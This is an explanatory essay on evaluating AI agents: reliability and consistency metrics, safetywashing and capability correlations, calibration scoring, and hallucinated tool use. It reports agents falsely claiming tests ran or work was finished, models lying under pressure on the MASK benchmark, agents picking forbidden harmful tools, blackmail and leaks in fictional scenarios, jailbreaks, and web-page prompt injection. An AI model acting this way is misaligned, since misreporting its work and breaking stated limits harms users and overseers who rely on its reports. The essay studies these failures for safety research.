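Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as "independent of raw accuracy". To test this, suppose agents A and B both improve from 80% to 99% accuracy, with A still failing the same tasks every time and B still failing at random.

| Agent | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 | Tasks with five matching outcomes | Expected outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
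| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 1.00 |
| B | 80% | 99.97% | 33% | 33% | 0.49 |
| A | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 1.00 |
| B | 99% | over 99.99% | 95% | 95% | 0.97 |

The published formula separates the two clearly at 80% but hardly at all at 99%. B's score doubled only because it has fewer failures, which are just as random as before.

The same thing happens to any agent. With many runs per task, an agent with an average success rate of a can't have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². At a 50% success rate, the score can be anything from 0 to 1. At 80% the minimum is 0.36, and at 99% it is 0.96. Consistency is therefore much more informative about mediocre agents than about excellent ones, whose scores must all be close to 1.

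Consistency doesn't always rise with success, though. If B's success rate rose from 20% to 50%, its consistency would fall, because it would go from usually failing to failing half the time. A's consistency stays at 1 however many tasks it learns to solve. So the weaker claim, that a more capable agent isn't automatically more reliable, still holds.

Their original formula was meant to go further and cancel out the effect of the success rate. It divided the variance of a task's outcomes by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate. But when every outcome is either a success or a failure, only one variance is possible at a given success rate, p̂(1 − p̂). The division therefore removed the information it was meant to isolate, and every task with mixed results scored zero. The outcome consistency of 30% to 75% that they first reported was actually the share of tasks on which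 all five runs agreed.

The team, at Princeton University, changed the formula after four readers pointed out the problem. It attributes the problem to a statistical adjustment for small samples, but removing that alone would still have left every mixed result at zero. Dividing by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any success rate, fixed this. The new formula gives a smooth scale but no longer corrects for success rate. An appendix to the final paper still describes the old normalization as isolating inconsistency from capability.

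*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that passes the test, the intraclass correlation coefficient, which psychologists and medical researchers use to check whether a measurement is repeatable. It divides the variance between tasks by the total variance, which also includes the variance between repeated runs of the same task. With many runs, A scores 1 and B scores 0, whether they succeed 80% or 99% of the time.

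This coefficient may not measure what a customer wants to know. At 99%, B nearly always does what it did last time, yet a score of 0 makes it look erratic. The coefficient also depends on the benchmark, because there is little variance between equally difficult tasks.

Consistency and success still rose together on this measure when Mustahsan and colleagues ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each GAIA question. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o succeeded 6.6% of the time with a coefficient of 0.30, while GPT-5 succeeded 44.2% of the time with a coefficient of 0.63. On the easiest, the coefficient was 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for GPT-5. Two models from one company are weak evidence, but the formula doesn't automatically make the coefficient rise with the success rate.

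The tracker's scores show a similar pattern across more models. Its 15 agents rank in nearly the same order by success rate as by overall reliability, with a rank correlation of about 0.88, where 1 would mean identical orders. Most of that comes from predictability, which has a correlation of about 0.90 with success rate, partly because the Brier score tends to rise with success. Consistency (0.57) and robustness (0.50) are much more weakly correlated with success rate, so they provide information that it leaves out.

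### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Measuring reliability separately may be a waste of effort if it mostly rises with success. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can correctly report complete confidence every time, just as a classifier that makes no errors can't be unfair to anyone. They reply that this argument only holds for perfect agents. Agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents solve the old ones, so the difference between an agent like A and one like B still matters.

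Someone might tolerate random failures in 1% of attempts, but for high-stakes autonomous work, Rabanser and colleagues think an agent would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that. By the formula, the minimum consistency at a 99.9% success rate is 0.996, so there would be almost no inconsistency left to measure.

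The results from Nadgir and colleagues give some support to each side. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in their benchmark, which left little room to measure further improvement. Among the five agents they ran repeatedly, the more successful ones were also more consistent, as the objection predicts. But none of the five had confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones better than guessing would. Without that signal, someone who needs to find the 7% of wrong results from an agent with a 93% success rate still has to check every result.

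Part of this disagreement is about what "reliability" means. Engineers traditionally define it as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a set time under set conditions. By that definition, reliability is mostly task success, so B at 99% is much more reliable than A at 80%. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the definition doesn't yet work for agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet, or under what conditions it will run. They present their measures as a first step and expect a more formal theory to follow. That is reasonable, but the gap they report between capability and reliability results partly from how they defined reliability.

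They also acknowledge that reliability may be improving quickly enough. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach a perfect score in about three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

They also acknowledge that they tested only two benchmarks, relied on a language model to judge safety, and chose the measures themselves, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Running the models at zero temperature may also have made some look more consistent than they are in normal use.

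The most serious limit may be that each benchmark was run with only one scaffold. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 18,000 agent runs on four scientific tasks, with changes to the instructions, time limit, model and other parts of the setup. About 54% of the variation in scores occurred between runs of an identical setup, which supports the complaint about benchmarks that run each task once. Of the factors changed, the information given to the agent mattered most, more than the size of the model, and better information also improved calibration. Telling an agent to check its work made little difference to its behavior, but giving it a dedicated checking tool made a large difference. A low reliability score may therefore reflect the software and instructions around a model as much as the model itself.

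Some kinds of reliability are also not always desirable. An agent that suggests the same ten ideas in every brainstorming session is consistent but not very useful, and one that always follows the same steps may get stuck where a more flexible agent would find another way. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to drop or reweight the measures that don't suit their purpose.

Whether reliability research is safety work depends most on what happens when someone tries to improve these scores. A developer could make B as consistent as A without changing its success rate by making it fail the same 20 tasks every time. That would be worth doing if B recognized those tasks and passed them to a person. Otherwise, the natural way to make B consistent is to make it succeed every time, which raises its success rate from 80% to 100%. Rabanser and colleagues expect reliability testing to speed up the development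 of more capable models. By contrast, an agent can improve its discrimination without solving any more tasks, by learning to flag its likely failures.

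## The finding that many safety benchmarks track general capability

A company that wants to show its new model is safer usually points to a higher score on a safety benchmark, which tests for something like truthfulness or resistance to misuse. But if that score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, the company can simply train a bigger model and present the higher score as safety progress, which is called safetywashing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capability.

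### From a table of scores to one correlation

The calculation starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. For the main results, Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which are trained to hold conversations and follow instructions, and twelve benchmarks covering areas such as school mathematics, medical exams and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others.

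They then used principal component analysis to reduce the twelve columns to one number per model. This method finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score is close to a plain average when models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at everything else, which was roughly the case here. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results, and all twelve benchmarks correlated with it at 61.5% or more. Capability scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B down to −7.56 for the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B.

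The last step is a Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the models. Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and again by safety benchmark score, then measured how well the two orders matched. Identical orders give 100%, unrelated orders give about 0, and reversed orders give −100%. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, so two pairs of neighbors have swapped places. The squared differences in rank (d²) add up to 4, and with n = 5 models the formula 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) gives 80%.

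Ren and colleagues call the result the capabilities correlation. Before calculating it, they reversed some scores so that a higher score always means a safer model. As a check, they correlated each safety benchmark with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for the 21 chat models whose training compute they could estimate.

They treat a correlation below 40% as low but set no fixed threshold for a high one. For comparison, they note that pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average, and that the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. A safety benchmark with a similar correlation to general capability is about as distinct from capability as one exam is from another.

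With only 26 models, the correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 70%, and one of 81% with a true value from about 61% to 91%. These ranges are too narrow, because the approximation treats the models as independent and eight of them belong to the same Qwen-1.5 family.

### Which benchmarks track capability

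| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
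| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| GCG attacks | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
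| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

All these figures are for chat models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

GPQA and QuALITY are included among safety benchmarks because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI on work that people cannot easily check. A model's own score on GPQA is a science exam result, so its high correlation with general capability is unsurprising. Ren and colleagues object when researchers develop ways to raise such scores and describe those methods as progress in oversight.

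ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what people consider wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it tends to behave. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why ETHICS tracks capability and the other two do not, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlations. Their results for adversarial tests support the warning. AdvGLUE, which is meant to measure robustness, adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences to a set of ordinary language tests. Its correlation with capability is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the original tests, so the changes did not weaken the correlation.

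That suggests an agent's success rate on reworded requests may be a poor measure of its robustness. The Princeton reliability index partly avoids this problem by dividing that rate by the agent's ordinary success rate.

Rule-following, which also matters in agents, has a more mixed relationship with general capability. On RuLES, a set of text scenarios with explicit rules, more capable models were somewhat better at following the rules in simple cases (a correlation of 41.6%), but hardly any better when a user tried to talk them out of a rule (16.1%).

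The weapons results are an extreme case because a model that knows more biology in general also knows more dangerous biology, so its WMDP safety score falls as it becomes more capable. A company therefore can't present a bigger model as safety progress on this benchmark. A rise in some safety scores also doesn't make a model safer overall, because the same increase in capability can raise its TruthfulQA score and make it more useful to someone planning an attack.

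Ren and colleagues cite BBQ, a social bias benchmark, as an example of safetywashing. One version asks questions whose context doesn't contain the answer, to see whether the model falls back on stereotypes, and its correlation with capability was −37.3%. The other version supplies the answer, so it is mainly a reading test, and its correlation was 76.8%. BBQ's creators included the second version only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues also blame less deliberate causes, such as a habit of treating anything from a safety team as safety research, and grant applications that describe capability work as safety work to appeal to funders.

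### Why calibration gives two answers

For calibration, the result depends on the metric. Ren and colleagues measured how well the chat models' confidence matched their results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and compared this with the models' accuracy on the same exam. The correlation was 95.5% when they used the Brier score and 20.1% when they used root-mean-square calibration error.

To calculate the second metric, researchers group answers by stated confidence and find the gap between that confidence and the share of right answers in each group. They then square the gaps, average them and take the square root. The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both, so the researchers subtracted each from 1 before correlating it with accuracy.

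The reason for the difference takes one line of algebra. Take all the tasks on which an agent states confidence c, and let a be the share of them that it gets right. It incurs a penalty of (1 − c)² with chance a and a penalty of c² with chance 1 − a, so its average penalty is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a).

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error, which is zero when confidence matches results. The second, the refinement term, depends only on how often the agent is right on those tasks.

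Suppose one agent succeeds 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every task, while another succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second has 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

A badly calibrated agent can even get a better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated one. If the second agent, which is right 90% of the time, always claimed to be certain, its score would be 0.10, still far better than the first agent's 0.24. Its reported confidence would have to drop to about 51% before its score was as bad as the first agent's.

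The refinement term does contain some useful information besides accuracy. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time, but reports 100% confidence on every success and 0% on every failure, has a perfect Brier score of zero. Its a is 1 in one group and 0 in the other, so the refinement term is zero. But if an agent can't tell its successes from its failures, a is about the same at every level of confidence, and the term depends only on the overall success rate. Many agents in the Princeton study were close to this on customer-service tasks.

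The formula can also give very weak agents a good score. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time and reports a 10% chance of success on each task has a Brier score of 0.09, the same as the agent that succeeds 90% of the time. In practice, weak agents rarely get this benefit, because they tend to be overconfident.

Rabanser and colleagues define predictability in their reliability index as one minus the Brier score. An agent that goes from 60% to 90% success while staying perfectly calibrated therefore raises its predictability from 0.76 to 0.91, even if it is no better at distinguishing its failures from its successes. Since predictability makes up a third of the index, overall reliability rises by 0.05, more than a quarter of the gap between the least successful agent in their data and the most reliable one. Their separate figures for calibration and discrimination are better evidence of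 whether an agent can predict its own failures.

Ren and colleagues think the Brier score works for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy stays roughly fixed, and misleads only when used to compare different models. Their case for calibration error is a little weaker than the 20.1% correlation suggests. On two other sets of questions, the correlation was 47.9% and 38.6%, although it fell to −7.0% and 31.0% after they adjusted each model's confidence with a standard correction.

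### Newer models and agents

The 2024 figures are now mostly of historical interest. The strongest models in the main analysis were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, and almost none of the benchmarks involved an agent taking actions. The text games in MACHIAVELLI came closest.

Correlations can also change as models improve. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a later project with several of the same researchers, notes that larger models used to do worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more human misconceptions. The trend later reversed with still larger models.

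MASK was designed so that greater capability alone would not raise a model's score. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs instead of with the facts. The researchers give the model a reason to lie, for example by asking it to write a press statement for a client with something to hide. They then ask neutrally about the same fact several times. If the neutral answers agree with each other but contradict what the model said under pressure, they count that statement as a lie. A false statement that matches the model's belief lowers its accuracy score but not its honesty score.

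On the MASK benchmark, accuracy had an 87.3% correlation with training compute across 27 models, while honesty had a −59.9% correlation. MASK clearly separates honesty from accuracy, but the negative figure may exaggerate how much less honest larger models are. MASK counts an answer as a lie only when the model has a consistent belief, and smaller models have fewer consistent beliefs, so fewer of their answers can count as lies.

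Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to agents in *PropensityBench*. They gave each agent a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool. They told it that either tool would work, but explicitly warned it not to use the harmful one. The safe tool then kept returning errors while messages added pressure, such as a deadline. Because the simulated tools supply any dangerous skill, the agent's choice depends much less on what it could do unaided. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79.0% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini did so 15.8% of the time when the tool's name sounded harmful and 59.3% when it sounded harmless, although the warnings were the same. Sehwag and colleagues found that this behavior was only weakly related to general capability.

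Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agent safety benchmarks more directly in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They ran four existing benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured general capability with MMLU and GPQA. In one of the four, R-Judge, the model reads records of agents at work and has to say which are unsafe. As with calibration, the correlation with capability depended on the metric. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 71%. Specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly accepts, correlated at only 16%. The correlation for specificity had been 85% when they had tested just nine models, which is a good reason to distrust correlations from small groups of models.

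R-Judge's headline score, F1, has a worse problem, because a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct.

Wang and colleagues also compared capability with three outcomes from outside those four benchmarks. Capability correlated at 60% with success on customer-service tasks, at −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at 8% with resisting jailbreaks. In a larger group of about 40 models, the correlation was −16% for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 34% for resisting jailbreaks, but the data are too noisy to show that either relationship really changed. On this evidence, capability is a much better predictor of whether an agent finishes its work than of whether it behaves safely. But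 MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, so the study can't rule out a stronger link between safe behavior and skill at planning or using tools.

Some agent benchmarks have the opposite weakness: they make incapable agents look safe. AgentHarm asks agents to carry out harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe, so a less capable agent can get a better safety score. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, found a similar case in WASP, which plants malicious instructions on web pages. The attacks at least partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. WASP's creators called this "security by incompetence". If those agents became more reliable at long tasks without learning to ignore such instructions, they would complete more of the attacks.

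In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both received perfect safety scores, but only because a filter in their developers' systems blocked the test prompts before they reached the model. Among models that received the prompts, scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A correlation between safety scores and capability that included the two filtered models would partly measure which companies run good filters. Those filters benefit customers, but they don't show whether models become safer as they become more capable.

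The Princeton data are still the best evidence on reliability in recent agents. By the 2024 standards, predictability is almost indistinguishable from success in these data, while the correlations of consistency and robustness with success fall between low and high. These correlations may overstate the link with general capability because they are with success on the same tasks rather than with a separate capability score.

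### What a correlation across models leaves out

The capabilities correlation compares finished models, so it can't show what a particular method does. Suppose a team trains agents to ask before deleting anything. Accidental deletions fall by half on every model the team tries, and the agents complete as many tasks as before. The method would be a clear gain in safety, even though a benchmark of accidental deletions might still correlate with capability at 90% if more capable agents already tended to make fewer of them. A method can also improve a score that has no correlation with capability and still make the model more capable.

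Ren and colleagues know that researchers can test a method on a fixed model, but they doubt that the practice will last once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a better model is an easy way to get a better score. In research on how well image classifiers cope with distorted pictures, early metrics corrected for general performance, but later work returned to ones that didn't. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a company compares its new model with its old one, but it doesn't count against a controlled experiment. In one such experiment, the MASK team raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2 percentage points by adding an instruction to be honest, an effect that a correlation across models could not have shown.

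Safety scores might also follow capability because more capable models are often newer, and developers may have put more safety training into them. The 2024 study's results for 27 base models help to test this. Base models have learned to predict text but haven't yet had the training that turns them into chat models and usually teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Their scores still correlated with capability at 69.7% on TruthfulQA, 70.3% on ETHICS and 80.4% on GPQA, so extra safety training can't be the main reason that these scores rise.

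More capable models tended to be less resistant to human-written jailbreaks, with a correlation of −79.2% in base models and −31.4% in chat models. The likely reason is that base models rarely refuse anything, so more capable ones produce better harmful text, and later training weakens that link. The correlation therefore depends on how developers trained the models as well as on what the benchmark measures.

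Wang and colleagues also found that, among models with similar knowledge scores, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in rank on the blackmail test and more than half on the jailbreak test. Someone could therefore get a high or low correlation just by choosing which developers' models to include.

A rank correlation also ignores the size of the improvement. If a safety score rose from 90.0% to 90.5% between the weakest model and the strongest, without ever falling, its correlation with capability would be 100%, but the gain would be too small for a company to advertise. The slope, meaning how much the safety score rises for a given rise in capability, is a better guide to how useful a benchmark would be for safetywashing. Ren and colleagues say a benchmark needs both a high correlation and a steep slope to be a serious problem, and they note that MACHIAVELLI scores barely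 change from model to model. However, their tables report correlations, not slopes.

The distinction helps in interpreting the Princeton results. Ranking agents by reliability gives nearly the same order as ranking them by success, as critics of reliability research might say. Reliability also improves slowly, as Rabanser and colleagues say, but this is partly due to how they built their scale.

### When a high correlation is good news

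Ren and colleagues want safety to eventually improve along with capability. They argue that researchers should judge a safety technique partly by how far it makes safety improve with scale, because developers will build bigger models anyway. An ideal technique would turn a problem that persists or worsens in larger models into one that shrinks as they grow. Once that happens, they say, researchers can move on to other problems.

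A high correlation is harder to interpret because successful safety research can produce it. In a hypothetical case, accidental deletions have nothing to do with capability today. Then somebody finds a way to train agents to consider the consequences of an action before taking it, and it works better in more capable agents because they foresee more of the consequences. A few years after every developer adopts the method, the deletion benchmark correlates with capability at 85%, and someone who saw only that number might dismiss the benchmark as a capability test.

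To tell the two situations apart, researchers would have to test models of several sizes with and without the technique. If safety rises with capability even without the technique, the benchmark was probably tracking capability. If safety rises with capability only when the technique is used, the technique created the link. Comparing base and chat models is a rough version of this experiment, but it cannot isolate the effect of safety training, because the same stage of training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

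## Hallucinated actions as errors of knowledge, confidence or honesty

A developer asks an agent to fix a rounding error in a billing program and run the program's tests. The agent edits the code, then replies that the error is gone and all the tests pass, but according to its log, it ran no tests.

The agent may have been mistaken. It may have run the test software in the wrong folder, where the software found no tests, and taken the lack of an error message for a pass. Or it may have left the testing to a subagent, a second agent it can call on, and repeated the subagent's false report. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on such reports without checking them.

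The agent may instead have been overconfident. Suppose the edit resembled others that had worked, so the tests had about a 70% chance of passing, and the agent wrote without qualification that they had passed.

Or the agent may have been dishonest. In that case, it would have answered no if somebody had asked it neutrally whether any tests had run, but it reported a pass anyway.

Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has true beliefs, a calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, and an honest model states what it believes. A "belief" here means the answer a model gives consistently when asked neutrally, which is how Ren and colleagues measured belief in MASK.

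A researcher could apply that idea to the billing agent by copying it just before its last message and asking the copy whether the tests had run. Asking the agent afterwards is less informative because the question may make it look again. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that said its change would create some missing database tables. The user restarted the server, got the same errors and complained. The agent then reread its code and found that it threw away every command meant to create the tables. Its admission shows that the claim was false, but not that the agent had any sign of this when it made the claim.

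### Which parts are safety goals

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that raising accuracy clearly advances general capability, so researchers who want to improve safety should work on calibration and honesty. TruthfulQA scores correlate highly with general capability, which fits their claim about accuracy.

The argument works well for the two extreme cases in the billing example. An agent becomes a better programmer when it learns to read test output correctly, but not when it learns to write "I didn't run the tests", which leaves the billing program unchanged.

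Calibration is harder to classify as safety or capability work. Suppose an agent makes 100 fixes, of which 20 are faulty. Each faulty fix that goes uncaught costs the customer $500, and having a person check a fix costs $50. If the agent sounds equally sure of every fix, the customer can accept them all and lose $10,000, or check them all for $5,000. Now suppose the agent flags the 30 fixes it is least sure of, and 18 of these are faulty. Checking the 30 costs $1,500 and the two missed faults cost $1,000, for a total of $2,500. This takes discrimination as well as calibration, since the agent has to tend to be less sure of faulty fixes than of good ones. The agent is now worth more to the customer and does less damage, although it solves no more tasks than before.

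Hendrycks and Mazeika could reply that commercial value differs from general capability. That is a fair answer to the handover case, but not to cases where the agent itself acts on its doubts. Suppose 70 of 100 fixes work at the first attempt. An overconfident agent submits all of them. A better-calibrated one runs the tests whenever it is unsure, finds 20 of the 30 faulty fixes and repairs ten, so its success rate rises to 80%. Better calibration can therefore directly raise the capability of an agent with tools, though not that of a chatbot that can only answer or decline.

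### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, explains why models guess at all. The explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen someone's birthday only once has little to learn it from. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They prove a more general result by turning the model into a classifier that sorts valid statements from invalid ones. Under their assumptions, the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate, even if the training text is perfectly accurate.

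A model could still avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". The second part of the explanation is that the later stages of training, and the benchmarks developers try to do well on, discourage this. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with chance p of being right earns p points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so guessing scores better on average even when the chance is only 1%. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent's code repairs work.

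They propose a penalty for wrong answers and an instruction that tells the model about it: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so the model does better to decline. With a 90% chance it scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer. Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the mainstream benchmarks, because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

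This explains only part of what the billing agent did. It was uncertain whether the tests would pass, so a guess makes sense under the usual scoring, but the log in the text the model was reading showed that they had not run. Falsely reporting that they had is rewarded when the grader sees only the final message. If the grader catches false reports with probability d, claiming success scores 1 − d on average and admitting the omission scores 0. A penalty would change this only if the grader sometimes checks the log. Smyth and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind, and they report that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

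Neither remedy teaches the model any new facts, so on Hendrycks and Mazeika's division both count as safety work.

### Hallucination on factual questions

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025), scores models much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. That amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, or a confidence threshold of 50%. At its launch in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54. The benchmark has changed since its launch, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is large.

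The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that declined every question would therefore score 0%. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a June blog post on arrowtsx.dev, listed rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2. Yet GLM-5.2 was only four points behind GPT-5.5 on a general capability index. By November, the still-unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of questions correctly, according to Voss (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*.

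The most knowledgeable model on the benchmark is Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% right. Its index is 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong and declined only 10%. That puts its hallucination rate at about 69%. The same arithmetic gives Gemini 4 Carbon about 56% right, 2% wrong and 42% declined. Which model looks better depends on the cost of a mistake:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Matching confidence threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
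|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 56 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 50 |

Only the middle row contains published scores. The bottom row is a little unfair to both models, since either might decline more often if told that mistakes counted so heavily.

So these models have improved in two ways that should be labelled differently. The best accuracy on the benchmark rose from 57% in the GPT-5.5 period to 68%, which is a capability gain. Gemini 4 Carbon is no more accurate than the earlier leaders but is far better at declining questions it can't answer. If Google achieved that through training, it is the sort of progress on calibration that Hendrycks and Mazeika want. But the benchmark doesn't measure what agents do with tools, and a model that declines obscure questions may still report a test run that never happened.

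### Invented tool calls

Training a model to reason better can make it hallucinate tools more often. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, chose 296 tools, wrote requests that each required a particular one, and then withheld that tool. In one version of the test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both was to say that it couldn't do the task.

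The small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hallucinated in 34.8% of cases when it had no tools available. Yin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it on tasks that required tools, and had it write out its reasoning before acting. Its score on those tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, but its hallucination rate rose to 90.2%. When they repeated the training without the written reasoning, the hallucination rate reached only 41.4%, though the task score also rose less, to 0.28. Training on school mathematics, which involved no tools, increased hallucination too. The model's ability to follow instructions fell by less than three percentage points, so a general decline in that ability can't explain the result.

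The effect was much weaker in the newer Qwen3 models. Switching on their reasoning mode raised the no-tool rate from 4.1% to 5.4% in one model and from 5.1% to 8.8% in a larger one. Model family mattered far more than whether the model reasoned. All of these were small models given a single request, so today's leading agents may behave differently.

It is also unclear what kind of error this is. In the no-tool version, the user asks for the missing tool by name, so the model may mistakenly believe that it exists. Yin and colleagues also used a simple classifier to distinguish correct from hallucinated responses based on the model's internal activity. It did somewhat better than chance, with about 64% accuracy or a little more in the later layers. This result is too weak to show that the model recognized that the tool was missing and proceeded anyway.

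Next, they tried to bring the hallucination rate back down. Telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given only reduced the rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, worked better. When the tool was missing, the preferred response said so. When the tool was available, the preferred response used it, so that the model wouldn't learn to always refuse. Hallucination fell to 55.8%, but the task score also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

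Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which is too strong a conclusion from one prompt and one training method on one small model. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that better models will stop hallucinating on their own. The capability training doubled the task score but made the agent much less trustworthy when a tool was missing. The abstention training did roughly the reverse, which at least rules out classing it as capability work.

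### False reports of finished work

Agents in recent tests have behaved much like the billing agent. *AgentSWE* (2026) had agents build and improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the record. In nine reports, the agents made unsupported claims, and in all nine they said the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program had produced the required output in two trials. It had run earlier versions, but never the file it delivered.

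In real use, agents rarely invent actions. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports sampled at random from developers' sessions with coding agents. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. Only 13 (4%) misstated what the agent had done or when, while 69% exaggerated what its work had achieved. One agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for its host program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start without hanging. It hung at the next attempt. That looks more like overconfidence than lying. Invented actions may be undercounted, however, because users can object only to what they notice.

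*Beyond fabrication* (2026) draws a similar distinction in papers written by AI research agents, between numbers that never came from any experiment and real results that the agent attached to the wrong experiment. Better record-keeping could fix the misattributed results but might do nothing about the fabricated numbers.

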